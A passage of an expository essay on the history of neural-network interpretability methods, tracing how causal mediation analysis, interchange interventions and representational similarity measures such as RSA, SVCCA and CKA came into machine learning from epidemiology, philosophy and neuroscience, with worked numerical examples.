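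Intervening on ten of the small model's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. Some heads seemed to have specialised. One attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, another to the words just after the mention of that person, and another to the person who did not fit the stereotype. Vig had already connected one of these heads with pronouns in 2019 by looking at visualisations of its attention. The intervention added evidence that the head affects what the model predicts.

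For the leading heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, as if the xz term in the worked example were close to zero. This surprised the researchers because GPT-2 is highly non-linear. The heads also acted largely independently. The sum of the effects of changing them one at a time was within 11.3 per cent of the effect of changing them all together. Other measures of bias, including one close to Pearl's original differences, gave similar results.

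### Interchange interventions

The other group, at Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They focused on how "not" reverses such inferences. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers".

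A short algorithm can handle these cases by working out which of the two words is more specific, storing the answer in a variable, reversing it if the sentences contain "not", and reporting the result. After standard training, BERT did not behave like this algorithm. It was right on 94.4 per cent of the examples without "not" but only 2.2 per cent of those with it. After further training on negated sentences, it scored 90 per cent on new ones about words it had never seen negated.

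To find out whether BERT now used something like the algorithm's variable, Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where it might be stored (three words at each of 12 layers). Probes could read the variable at 34 of them, which hardly narrowed the search. The researchers therefore used what they called an interchange intervention. They ran BERT on two examples, copied the activation vector at one place from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue.

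Suppose the first example infers "not elms" from "not trees", and the second infers "dogs" from "pugs". The first goes from a general word to a specific one, and the second does the reverse. If the copied vector holds this word relation, the algorithm predicts that BERT will change its answer on the first example from "follows" to "does not follow". If the two examples have the same word relation, the answer should not change.

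Geiger and colleagues made about 7 million of these swaps at the most promising place, one for every pair among their 2,678 examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which BERT always changed its answer as the algorithm predicted. If the swaps had affected BERT at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been below one in a hundred million. The largest group is less than 4 per cent of the dataset, but larger ones may exist, because the researchers searched only one place exhaustively and used a quick method to find the groups. They concluded that BERT at least partly implements the algorithm, and acknowledged that their technique was "not yet formally grounded".

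*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing theory. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a set of neurons, and changing a variable has the same result as making the corresponding change to those neurons. The paper gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a location L. To test this, a researcher runs the network on the input (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, then replaces the activations at L with those from the input (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is correct, the output should now be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other output counts against it.

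They tested the theory on a harder inference task with several quantifiers and negations. BERT answered 88 per cent of the test questions correctly, and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network, answered 46 per cent. For almost every step of the algorithm that had generated the correct answers, they found a sizeable group of examples on which BERT behaved as predicted. The groups for the LSTM were much smaller. Probes again detected the information at almost every location tested, while the swaps identified only a few.

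### How much of this came from mediation analysis

An interchange intervention is the same operation used to define a natural indirect effect. It keeps the input fixed and gives a component the value it would have had on another input. Mediation analysis measures how far the output moves, while causal abstraction tests whether it moves to the value that a stated algorithm predicts.

Despite this overlap, Geiger's line of work owes little directly to mediation analysis. The 2020 paper cites Pearl's article on direct and indirect effects, but only as a reference for causal models in general. It credits the philosopher Thomas Icard with the idea that an algorithm can be understood as a causal model, an idea Icard had set out in 2017. It also cites Vig's work, mainly as an example of intervening on a network and for the point that probes cannot establish causes. A later paper in this line, *Inducing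 Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), draws on theories that define causes by the effects of interventions and on theories of abstraction. The theories of abstraction were recent. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues published on the subject in 2016, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern in 2019, so the delay before Geiger's 2021 paper was two to five years.

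The two approaches have since merged. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) discusses both 2020 papers under the heading of causal mediation. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) treats interchange interventions as the key technique of causal mediation analysis, gives activation patching as another name for them, and credits both groups. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) instead derives mediation analysis as a special case of causal abstraction, with only three variables in a chain. A reader who learned the subject from these later papers could easily think that all of it came from epidemiology.

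### Interventions without mediation theory

Researchers had been interfering with networks since the 1980s. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history and survey of causal interpretability, begins with the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. That paper determined what each unit did by inspecting the weights. According to the survey, interest in interventions had not yet developed in the following years because networks were small enough to understand directly or after pruning (removing units that contribute little).

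But pruning itself involves a causal question. In 1988 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky estimated how much a network's error would rise without each unit, and removed the units that mattered least. In cognitive science, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network in 1991 to turn written words into meanings, then removed some of its units and connections. The damaged network confused words with similar meanings and words with similar spellings, as some patients with brain injuries do. Mozer and Smolensky wanted smaller networks, and Hinton and Shallice wanted to explain the patients' errors. Neither pair was trying to find out how a large, opaque model worked, which may be why interpretability researchers did not build on their experiments.

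Interventions became more common in interpretability in 2017 and 2018. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used it to shift a recurrent language model's internal state toward the correct number. The model then made fewer subject-verb agreement errors. A team led by David Bau studied GANs, a type of image generator, by forcing individual units on or off. Switching off units associated with trees, for example, removed trees from the generated pictures. The team could show that a unit mattered without using mediation theory.

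Setting a unit to zero, the simplest form of ablation, takes one extra run and produces a causal result, but it measures something different from mediation analysis. Suppose a network computes y = 5w + 3z, where w is 1 on every input and z is 0 for "nurse" and 1 for "man". Setting w to zero lowers the output by 5, so w looks like the more important unit. But copying w from the "man" run into the "nurse" run changes nothing, because w has the same value in both, while copying z raises the output by 3. A researcher interested in gender would want to find z, because only z carries the difference between the two inputs.

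Mediation analysis therefore offered a real but modest gain to anyone who already did ablations. If the modest gain had held people back, we would expect to find papers from before 2020 that considered mediation analysis but used ablation instead. Mueller and colleagues mention none in their history. Probing was also far more popular than ablation in language model research at the time, and Mueller and colleagues think its lack of causal evidence probably led people to look for something better. The small expected gain may have kept a few people from looking further, but there is little evidence for this here.

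The length of the delay again depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Year | Years until 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Kenny's regressions | 1986 | 34 |
| Robins and Greenland's definitions | 1992 | 28 |
| Pearl's natural effects | 2001 | 19 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 |
| First transformers | 2017 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1 |

Vig and colleagues used Pearl's formulas, so the raw delay is 19 years. The adjusted delay is one year if counted from GPT-2. The eight years between AlexNet and their paper are harder to explain by a lack of suitable networks. Researchers in that period mostly used visualisations and similar tools, which were fast enough for the new, larger models.

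Researchers were using the method widely within about three years. By 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues had used a variant of it to locate where language models store facts, and Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses to predict who receives an object in a sentence.

### What was left to borrow

In studies of people, mediation analysis is difficult mostly because the effects are hard to estimate. The natural direct effect involves y(1, z(0)), the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but uses as much aspirin as they would have used without it. Nobody can observe this outcome, because a patient who took the drug did not also go without it, so their aspirin use without the drug is unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. To estimate natural effects, they have to assume, among other things, that no unmeasured factor influences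 both mediator and outcome. They also usually need a "cross-world" assumption about how a person's mediator under one treatment relates to their outcome under another. No experiment can check this assumption directly, because the same person can't be in both situations at once.

A researcher can run a network on "nurse", run it again on "man", and copy a number from one run to the other. Vig and colleagues pointed out that their version of mediation analysis therefore avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference. Geiger, Lu and colleagues likewise described networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". Researchers studying networks therefore didn't need the proofs about when data on people are good enough, which take up much of the mediation literature.

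Vig and colleagues mainly borrowed a definition. It specifies which two runs to compare and what to hold fixed, and it separates the effect that passes through a component from the effect that bypasses it. A programmer with no knowledge of epidemiology could have thought of copying an activation, and Geiger's group arrived at the same operation in a different way. This makes the 19-year delay less striking, because the useful part of what was borrowed fits into three lines of algebra.

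The same fact may help explain why interpretability researchers overlooked the match between mediation analysis and their own work. Anyone who opened a paper on mediation in 2015 would have found long discussions of unmeasured factors and untestable assumptions. Interpretability researchers have none of these problems and could reasonably have concluded that the method did not apply to them. This is a guess, since no researcher is on record as having rejected mediation analysis for that reason.

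The older literature also went beyond the basic definitions. In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl studied effects along particular paths through a causal graph. Vig and colleagues called such effects a promising direction, and by 2022 Wang's group was using a simple form of path patching, which changes what one component receives from another without changing the first component's other inputs. The idea reached interpretability 17 years after it was published, but only two years after mediation analysis did.

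Interactions remain a problem even in a network. In the table for y = 2x + 3z + xz, copying the new value of z into the original run raises the outcome by 3, and copying the old value into the changed run lowers it by 4. Interpretability researchers now call the first "noising" and the second "denoising", and in 2024 Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda recommended doing both. Robins and Greenland had already separated the two cases in 1992, with their pure and total effects. A network with thousands of mediators has far more interactions than the example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), on hidden interaction effects in activation patching, cites a 2021 article on the cross-world assumption from the journal *Epidemiology*, so interpretability researchers are still drawing on the epidemiology literature.

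### The people who knew both fields

Daniel Nevo, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study, is a statistician at Tel Aviv University. In 2017 he had co-written a paper on estimating the mediation proportion, the share of an effect that passes through a mediator. Most of his co-authors on the GPT-2 study were computer scientists, and Yonatan Belinkov, one of its three lead authors, had recently co-written a survey that described the limits of probing. The team therefore included people who knew mediation analysis and people who knew the problems with probing. The paper does not record who suggested using mediation analysis.

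Icard, a philosopher who works on logic and causality, played a similar part at Stanford. He had also written about the logic of words like "not", which Geiger's group used as its test case. The group relied on his work on both subjects in its 2020 paper, before he joined them for the 2021 paper.

If a method needs a specialist to bring it into a field, other people in the field probably either did not know the method or did not see its use. In this case, at least some of them probably knew of it, because Pearl was a prominent AI researcher and had published his definitions at an AI conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The general idea of treating a network as a causal model also existed before 2020. Aditya Chattopadhyay and colleagues had used it in 2019 to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. That same year, two statisticians, Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor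 Hastie, applied mediation analysis to machine learning models. Vig and colleagues noted that Zhao and Hastie used simple examples and measured only total effects and controlled direct effects, which hold the mediator at a value the researcher chooses. Controlled direct effects have no indirect counterpart, so they cannot measure how much of an effect passes through a neuron.

By 2019, the knowledge was available within computer science, and several people were close to the same idea. For at least the last few years of the delay, it therefore seems more likely that researchers didn't recognise that the method fit their problem than that they didn't know about it. The case for this is weak, because researchers who work on language models may never read the proceedings of a conference on uncertainty.

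### Old objections to counterfactual methods

Researchers who use mediation analysis or interchange interventions identify a cause by asking what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers have debated this approach since David Lewis proposed a version of it in 1973, and they have found a number of cases that it handles badly. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that interpretability researchers had adopted the approach without paying attention to these cases, and that some of them are common in neural networks.

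One problem is redundancy. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the rocks hit it together, either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one rock at a time therefore suggests that neither mattered. Similarly, if a network computes the larger of two activations and both are 1, setting one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it.

A related case is preemption, in which a backup takes over when the main cause is absent. Wang's group found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones. A researcher who disables one head at a time will find the main head but miss the backup.

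Causal dependence is also not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so survival does not depend on the boulder. Similarly, an early component in a network may strongly affect a middle component, and the middle component may affect the output, yet the early component may have no measurable effect on the output.

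Mueller demonstrated this problem in a small language model, Pythia-70M. An earlier study had mapped the features the model uses to continue numbered lists. The map included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that explained how the model computed it, because the study had kept only components that affected the final prediction. When Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature as the target, he found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for series of numbers, to features for increasing series.

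He recommended testing components in combination, using more varied inputs, and activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as disabling it where it is active. In the example where the output is the larger of two activations, raising either one from 0 to 1 while the other is 0 changes the output, so this test finds both causes. He also advised researchers to keep some components that affect only their neighbours. Testing every combination is impossible for a network of realistic size. Vig and colleagues had partly dealt with this problem in 2020 by building groups one head at a time, always adding the head that most increased the joint effect.

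Mueller's objections are narrow. He acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. Components with similar functions usually add to each other's effects, so each one remains detectable. He also kept the counterfactual approach. Many alternatives to it exist because counterfactuals are hard to observe outside the laboratory, but they are easy to produce in a neural network. His paper does suggest that interpretability researchers borrowed incompletely from causal theory. They adopted its definitions in 2020, and Mueller was still pointing out the known exceptions four years later.

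### The comparison with neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already learned to distinguish what a cell responds to from how it affects behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that interpretability has followed the same course as neuroscience, including its mistakes. Early neuroscientists found cells that responded to faces or to bars at a certain angle, and proposed that such cells explained how the brain recognises objects. Later work showed that large populations of cells carry the information jointly, and experimenters began to silence or stimulate cells to see which ones affected behaviour. Researchers on image networks likewise began with units that responded to recognisable objects, then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

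Vig's and Geiger's groups had addressed this confusion in 2020. Hu and colleagues go further and argue that an intervention can also mislead, because it shows that a component matters without showing what it computes. When experimenters briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the loss of song does not prove that the region produces it. Language models present a similar difficulty. When an experimenter removes an attention head, later components partly compensate, and the amount of compensation varies with the input.

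As a remedy, they propose stating in advance what a component is supposed to compute, deriving predictions that rival accounts don't share, and choosing interventions that distinguish between the accounts. Their example is an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half of the brain, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both halves, it did not. The comparison showed that each half can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

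Interchange interventions already meet part of this demand, because the algorithm predicts a specific output for each swap. An indirect effect alone does not, since it measures only the size of the change. The historical parallel is a less certain explanation for the delay. Hu and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the parallel, and the resemblance does not show that interpretability would have moved faster if researchers had given neuroscience more attention. Criticism of probes within their own field led Vig and colleagues to distinguish information that is present in a model from information the model uses.

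## Representational similarity analysis

An experimenter can copy an activation between two runs of the same network because each number in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other. If two networks were trained separately, the seventeenth neuron in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other, even if the networks share a design and learned from the same examples. Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem when they compare a human brain with a monkey's, or a brain with a computer model.

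Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing how each system relates the stimuli to one another, instead of comparing the activity patterns themselves. The method, usually shortened to RSA, works as follows:

1. Show both systems the same stimuli and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes.
2. Within each system, measure how much the patterns differ for every pair of stimuli. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones.
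3. Put these numbers in a table with one row and one column per stimulus, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
4. Correlate the entries of one system's matrix with those of the other's.
5. Shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and repeat step 4, to find out how often chance alone gives such a high correlation.

The two systems can have any number of units, because the size of each matrix depends only on the number of stimuli. In an example with three stimuli, A, B and C, the first system has one neuron, with activations of 1, 0 and 5. The second has two neurons, and only the distances between its activation patterns matter here.

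| Pair | Distance in system 1 | Distance in system 2 | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B and C | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Both systems put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.999, because the distances are not quite proportional. But three distances can fall into only six orders, so two unrelated systems would give the same order about one time in six, which is why real studies need many more stimuli.

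Kriegeskorte and two groups of co-authors applied the method in two studies published in 2008. The paper that named it compared computational models of varying complexity with brain scans from two visual areas. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. A companion study used 92 images, which form 4,186 pairs, to compare the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in recognising objects, in humans and monkeys. The human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from electrodes in single cells. *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) reports that the two species grouped the objects into similar categories, but the human area distinguished human faces better and the monkey area distinguished monkey and ape faces better.

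### From the shapes of states to networks that name colours

The idea of comparing relations goes back at least to 1970, when the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people how similar the shapes of various American states were. People gave much the same answers whether they saw outlines or only the states' names. Shepard and Chipman argued that a mental representation of Colorado need not be rectangular, as long as it is related to the representation of Oregon in the way that Colorado's shape is related to Oregon's. They called this correspondence between relations a second-order isomorphism.

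In 1998 Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this principle. He proposed that the brain represents a shape by its similarity to a few familiar reference shapes, so that similar objects produce similar internal responses. The same year, he and his colleagues applied the idea to fMRI. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods, describes how they mapped the similarities between voxel patterns for different objects and found that these closely matched people's judgements of similarity. Brain researchers were therefore using much of RSA ten years before it was named.

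By then, researchers were comparing artificial networks in the same way. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) addressed a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a network's activation pattern depends on its position relative to the network's other patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could then tell whether two networks meant the same thing, because their neurons span different spaces. Laakso, who worked in a philosophy department, and Cottrell, a computer scientist, replied that one could measure the distance between every pair of patterns in each network and correlate the two lists of distances.

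They tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the light measurements in one of four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sense organs of different species. They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units but different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings had correlations above 0.8 for three of the encodings, but lower correlations with the fourth, which numbered the samples in order.

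Part of this agreement could have come from the inputs, since those three encodings were already correlated at about 0.6 or more. Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment, which varied the number of hidden units from 3 to 10, gives better evidence. The networks' distances had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.23 with the distances between the inputs for one encoding and 0.33 for the other. The networks had therefore learned a common arrangement of colours that did not simply reproduce the one in the inputs.

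Measured from 2008, the raw delay for RSA is minus ten years, because Laakso and Cottrell's work on artificial networks appeared in 1998. By 2009 Kriegeskorte was citing a longer version of that work, from 2000, as a related approach, but the citation does not show that he got the idea there. He wrote that RSA is "deeply rooted in the similarity analyses of mathematical psychology" and cited Shepard and Chipman first. In 1998 Laakso and Cottrell cited neither Shepard nor Edelman, but they did mention psychologists who had used multidimensional scaling, a technique Shepard helped develop for turning similarity judgements into a map. Most likely, both fields took the idea from psychology. Kriegeskorte had studied psychology and computer science before he went into brain imaging, so he was well placed to combine these fields.

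The first use on networks came 28 years after Shepard and Chipman's paper, and 12 years after 1986, when backpropagation made networks with hidden units practical to train. Even 12 years may overstate the delay, because in 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had grouped the hidden activations of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, by how close they were. The groups matched the way people hear speech sounds. Laakso and Cottrell wanted to improve on this method because it produces tree diagrams, and they knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two tree diagrams are.

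### Image networks and brains

Kriegeskorte and his colleagues had tested several models of object recognition against the human and monkey data, and none explained the similarities well. In his 2009 review, he suspected that a model would have to learn the categories from labelled examples. Three years later, he could test this with AlexNet, which was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

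Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte published the test in 2014. They computed dissimilarity matrices for 37 models, including a deep network of AlexNet's type, and compared them with matrices from the inferior temporal cortex. Models that learned without labels largely failed to reproduce the brain's grouping into categories. The deep network came closest, but it explained the data fully only after the researchers reweighted its features and added units that separated animate from inanimate objects and faces from other things. This result supports the 2009 suspicion, though the researchers had built the relevant category distinctions into the final model.

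Representational similarity analysis reached modern deep networks two years after AlexNet, through the laboratory that had named the method. The laboratory wanted to explain the brain and used the network as a hypothesis about how the brain works. Researchers who wanted to understand the networks themselves started with other methods.

### SVCCA and the alignment of neurons

In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues asked whether image networks with different random starting weights learn the same representations, a question close to one Laakso and Cottrell had asked in 1998. Li's team looked for pairs of individual neurons that responded alike. In *SVCCA* (2017), Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues extended the search to combinations of neurons.

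Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) describes each neuron by the list of its activations over a whole dataset, and each layer by all the linear combinations of its neurons' lists. It first discards minor directions in each layer, keeping enough to explain 99 per cent of the variation. It then uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that Harold Hotelling published in 1936, to find the pair of neuron combinations, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly. It repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to get the similarity score.

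Raghu and colleagues used the method to compare a network with itself at different stages of training. Layers near the input generally settled into their final form before later ones, which suggested that freezing the early layers partway through training could save computation. They also found that the network kept nearly its full accuracy when a layer of 512 neurons was restricted to 25 directions picked out by SVCCA. This experiment changed what the network could use, so it provides more evidence about the network's behaviour than a similarity score alone would.

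### Centered kernel alignment

Canonical correlation ignores any reversible linear change to a layer's activations, such as rotating them or stretching them in one direction. Raghu and colleagues considered this a strength, since the next layer's weights could undo such a change without affecting the output. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that this discards too much information when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples. A reversible linear change can then turn almost any set of activations into any other, so a measure that ignores all such changes has to give almost every pair the same score.

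They preferred a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale but keeps the relative distances between inputs. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, and Y the corresponding table for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. The same number results from multiplying XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and adding up the products. These two tables contain the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network, so CKA compares the networks' views of the inputs without matching any neurons.

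To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network with different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Canonical correlation (average) | 1.4% |
| SVCCA (average correlation, as in 2017) | 9.9% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
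| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The result was less one-sided for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well and one version of canonical correlation was among the best. CKA could also reveal redundant layers. In a network eight times as deep as the basic design, more than half the layers resembled the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that the later layers added nothing to accuracy.

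### Williams's proof

CKA starts from similarities, while RSA usually starts from distances. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved that this difference does not matter if both methods centre their tables. Centring subtracts the averages of an entry's row and column from that entry, then adds the average of the whole table.

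Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product between a system's responses to inputs i and j. The squared distance between the responses is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Centring removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j. This leaves the centred table of similarities multiplied by −2. Both methods then compare two tables by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the tables' norms. Multiplying both tables by −2 does not change the cosine, so the two scores are identical.

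The centring step can make a large difference. For example, suppose two systems have one neuron each, with activations for A, B and C of (2, 0, 1) in the first and (3, 3, 0) in the second. The first mainly distinguishes A from B, while the second responds equally to A and B but differently to C. The squared distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are (4, 1, 1) in the first system and (0, 9, 9) in the second. Their cosine similarity is 1/3 without centring and 0 with it. The ordinary correlation of the three distances, which Laakso and Cottrell used, is −1. Williams noted that for three points in a plane, the uncentred cosine can never fall below 1/3, so even very different systems look somewhat alike on that measure.

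The proof covers squared distances compared by cosine, but not rank correlation, which many brain researchers use. Williams also showed that a common non-linear version of CKA corresponds to a form of the topological RSA that Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) proposed in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. Both count small distances fully and treat all large ones as about equal. Such links are useful partly because error estimates worked out for one method apply to the other.

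Dino Sejdinovic and colleagues had published essentially the same mathematics in 2013 while studying tests of statistical independence. Kornblith and colleagues cited their article for a related point in the main paper on CKA in 2019. People comparing networks and brains still largely overlooked the result until Williams first presented his version at a workshop in 2024, 11 years after it was published. In this case, they had the source at hand for the last five of those years but did not see all that it implied.

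### Who knew about the older work

Kornblith and colleagues knowingly borrowed from neuroscience. They wrote that the neuroscience literature on RSA had inspired them, used its term "representational similarity matrices", and cited Kriegeskorte, Edelman, and Laakso and Cottrell. Kornblith had a doctorate in neuroscience and had co-written a study of the macaque visual system. They also traced the formula through statistics. Linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier published in 1976, so the raw delay counted from that year was 43 years.

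None of the SVCCA paper's 21 references is to RSA, Edelman, or Laakso and Cottrell. The earliest work it cites on whether networks learn the same representations is Li's, from 2015. The omission is hard to attribute to distance from neuroscience as a whole. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, did his doctorate with Olshausen, the co-inventor of sparse coding. The paper also cites a 2015 study by David Sussillo and colleagues that used canonical correlation to compare an artificial network with recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. But neuroscience is a large field, and someone trained in the theory of image statistics might not follow methods for analyzing brain scans.

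SVCCA aligns combinations of neurons, whereas RSA avoids aligning anything, so SVCCA is a different solution to the same problem rather than a reinvention of RSA. Raghu and colleagues probably arrived at the problem without knowing of RSA. They could have known of it and left it out because they wanted a measure that ignored all linear changes, but researchers usually mention earlier attempts at their own question when they know of them. The belief that the subject was new also persisted. In 2020, 22 years after the colour experiments, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, which Raghu co-wrote, called SVCCA one of the first algorithms for comparing networks whose neurons do not correspond.

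### Language and linguistic structure

Researchers in natural language processing took up RSA under its own name at about the same time. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni used it on pairs of small networks, rather than language models, that learn to communicate by playing a game. One network receives two images and sends a symbol, which the other must use to pick out the target image. Earlier studies had looked mostly at the symbols, but Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the similarities between images inside each network. They found that these similarities matched almost perfectly across the two networks but did not capture what the images depicted. The networks had therefore communicated successfully without anything like the concepts "dog" or "boat".

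Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi (2019) used RSA to compare a network's activations with syntax trees, the branching diagrams that linguists draw of a sentence's grammar. For the trees, RSA requires only a measure of how similar they are to each other, which can be found by counting the fragments they share. An ordinary correlation between trees and activations would make no sense, because a tree is not a list of numbers. Chrupała and Alishahi first tested the method on an artificial language of arithmetic expressions, for which they knew what networks should have learned, and got the results they expected. They then applied it to English sentences and models including BERT.

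Samira Abnar and colleagues (2019) compared four language models with each other and with fMRI scans of people reading a story. They also introduced representational stability analysis, which compares a model with itself as one setting changes, here the amount of preceding text. The models differed surprisingly strongly in how much the earlier text affected them. The scans appeared to contain a signal of shallow language processing, but the researchers found no evidence of deeper processing that combines information across sentences, perhaps because of limits in the scans as much as in the models.

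| Comparison | Year | Years after RSA got its name | Years after the networks existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour networks with each other | 1998 | −10 | 12 |
| Deep image networks with brains | 2014 | 6 | 2 |
| Deep image networks with each other, using CKA | 2019 | 11 | 7 |
| BERT with syntax trees and other models | 2019 | 11 | 1 |

The seven-year delay for image networks is the hardest to justify. Computing power was not an obstacle, since the colour experiments had run on 1990s computers. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provided free software and listed comparisons between a model's processing stages among its uses. From 2015, researchers were also publishing on the question the method answers. The remaining explanations are that they didn't know about the method or expected to gain little from it, and the missing citations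 make the first more likely. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these measures, also describes disconnected lines of research and notes that machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science had worked independently on comparing representations.

### Weaknesses of the scores

Two systems can arrange stimuli in the same way even if they respond to different features. For example, one system might respond only to an object's size and another only to its brightness. If three objects have sizes of 1, 2 and 4 and brightnesses of 1, 2 and 4, the two systems produce identical distances and RSA gives a perfect score. If the brightnesses are instead 2, 4 and 1, the rank correlation falls to −0.5, although neither system has changed.

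In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues found both effects in more realistic settings, using computational models and data from primate and human brains. Systems that demonstrably worked in different ways got high similarity scores when features happened to occur together in the stimuli, and scores changed with the choice of test stimuli. They suggested this could explain why studies comparing deep networks with primate vision have reached contradictory conclusions.

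One reply is that RSA does not claim to identify a mechanism. *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*, a set of workshop slides by Kriegeskorte (2015), makes the narrower claim that if two populations of neurons have the same geometry, then neurons further along can read the same information from both. In the example with size and brightness, this is true for the first three objects. The reply defends the method, but it does not justify inferring from a high score that a network sees as people do. Researchers would need stimuli that separate the rival explanations, or interventions on the network, to show that.

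Outliers are a further problem, especially for CKA. When each system has a single neuron, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two neurons. It was 0 for the systems with activations (2, 0, 1) and (3, 3, 0). If both systems have an activation of 21 for a fourth input, CKA jumps to about 0.97, even though their activations for the first three inputs are still uncorrelated. Using ranked distances reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In 2022 MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that a researcher could substantially change a real network's CKA scores while barely affecting its behaviour.

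Even noise can produce a high score. If two networks each have p neurons with random, unrelated activations on n inputs, linear CKA averages roughly p/(n + p). With 9,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.9. This happens because random patterns in a space with so many dimensions are all about equally far apart, and two tables of nearly equal distances look alike. Le Song and colleagues had published an unbiased estimate of the underlying quantity in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues cited it. The bias is severe in many comparisons with brain data because they involve few stimuli and many recorded units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addressed it for both kinds of network.

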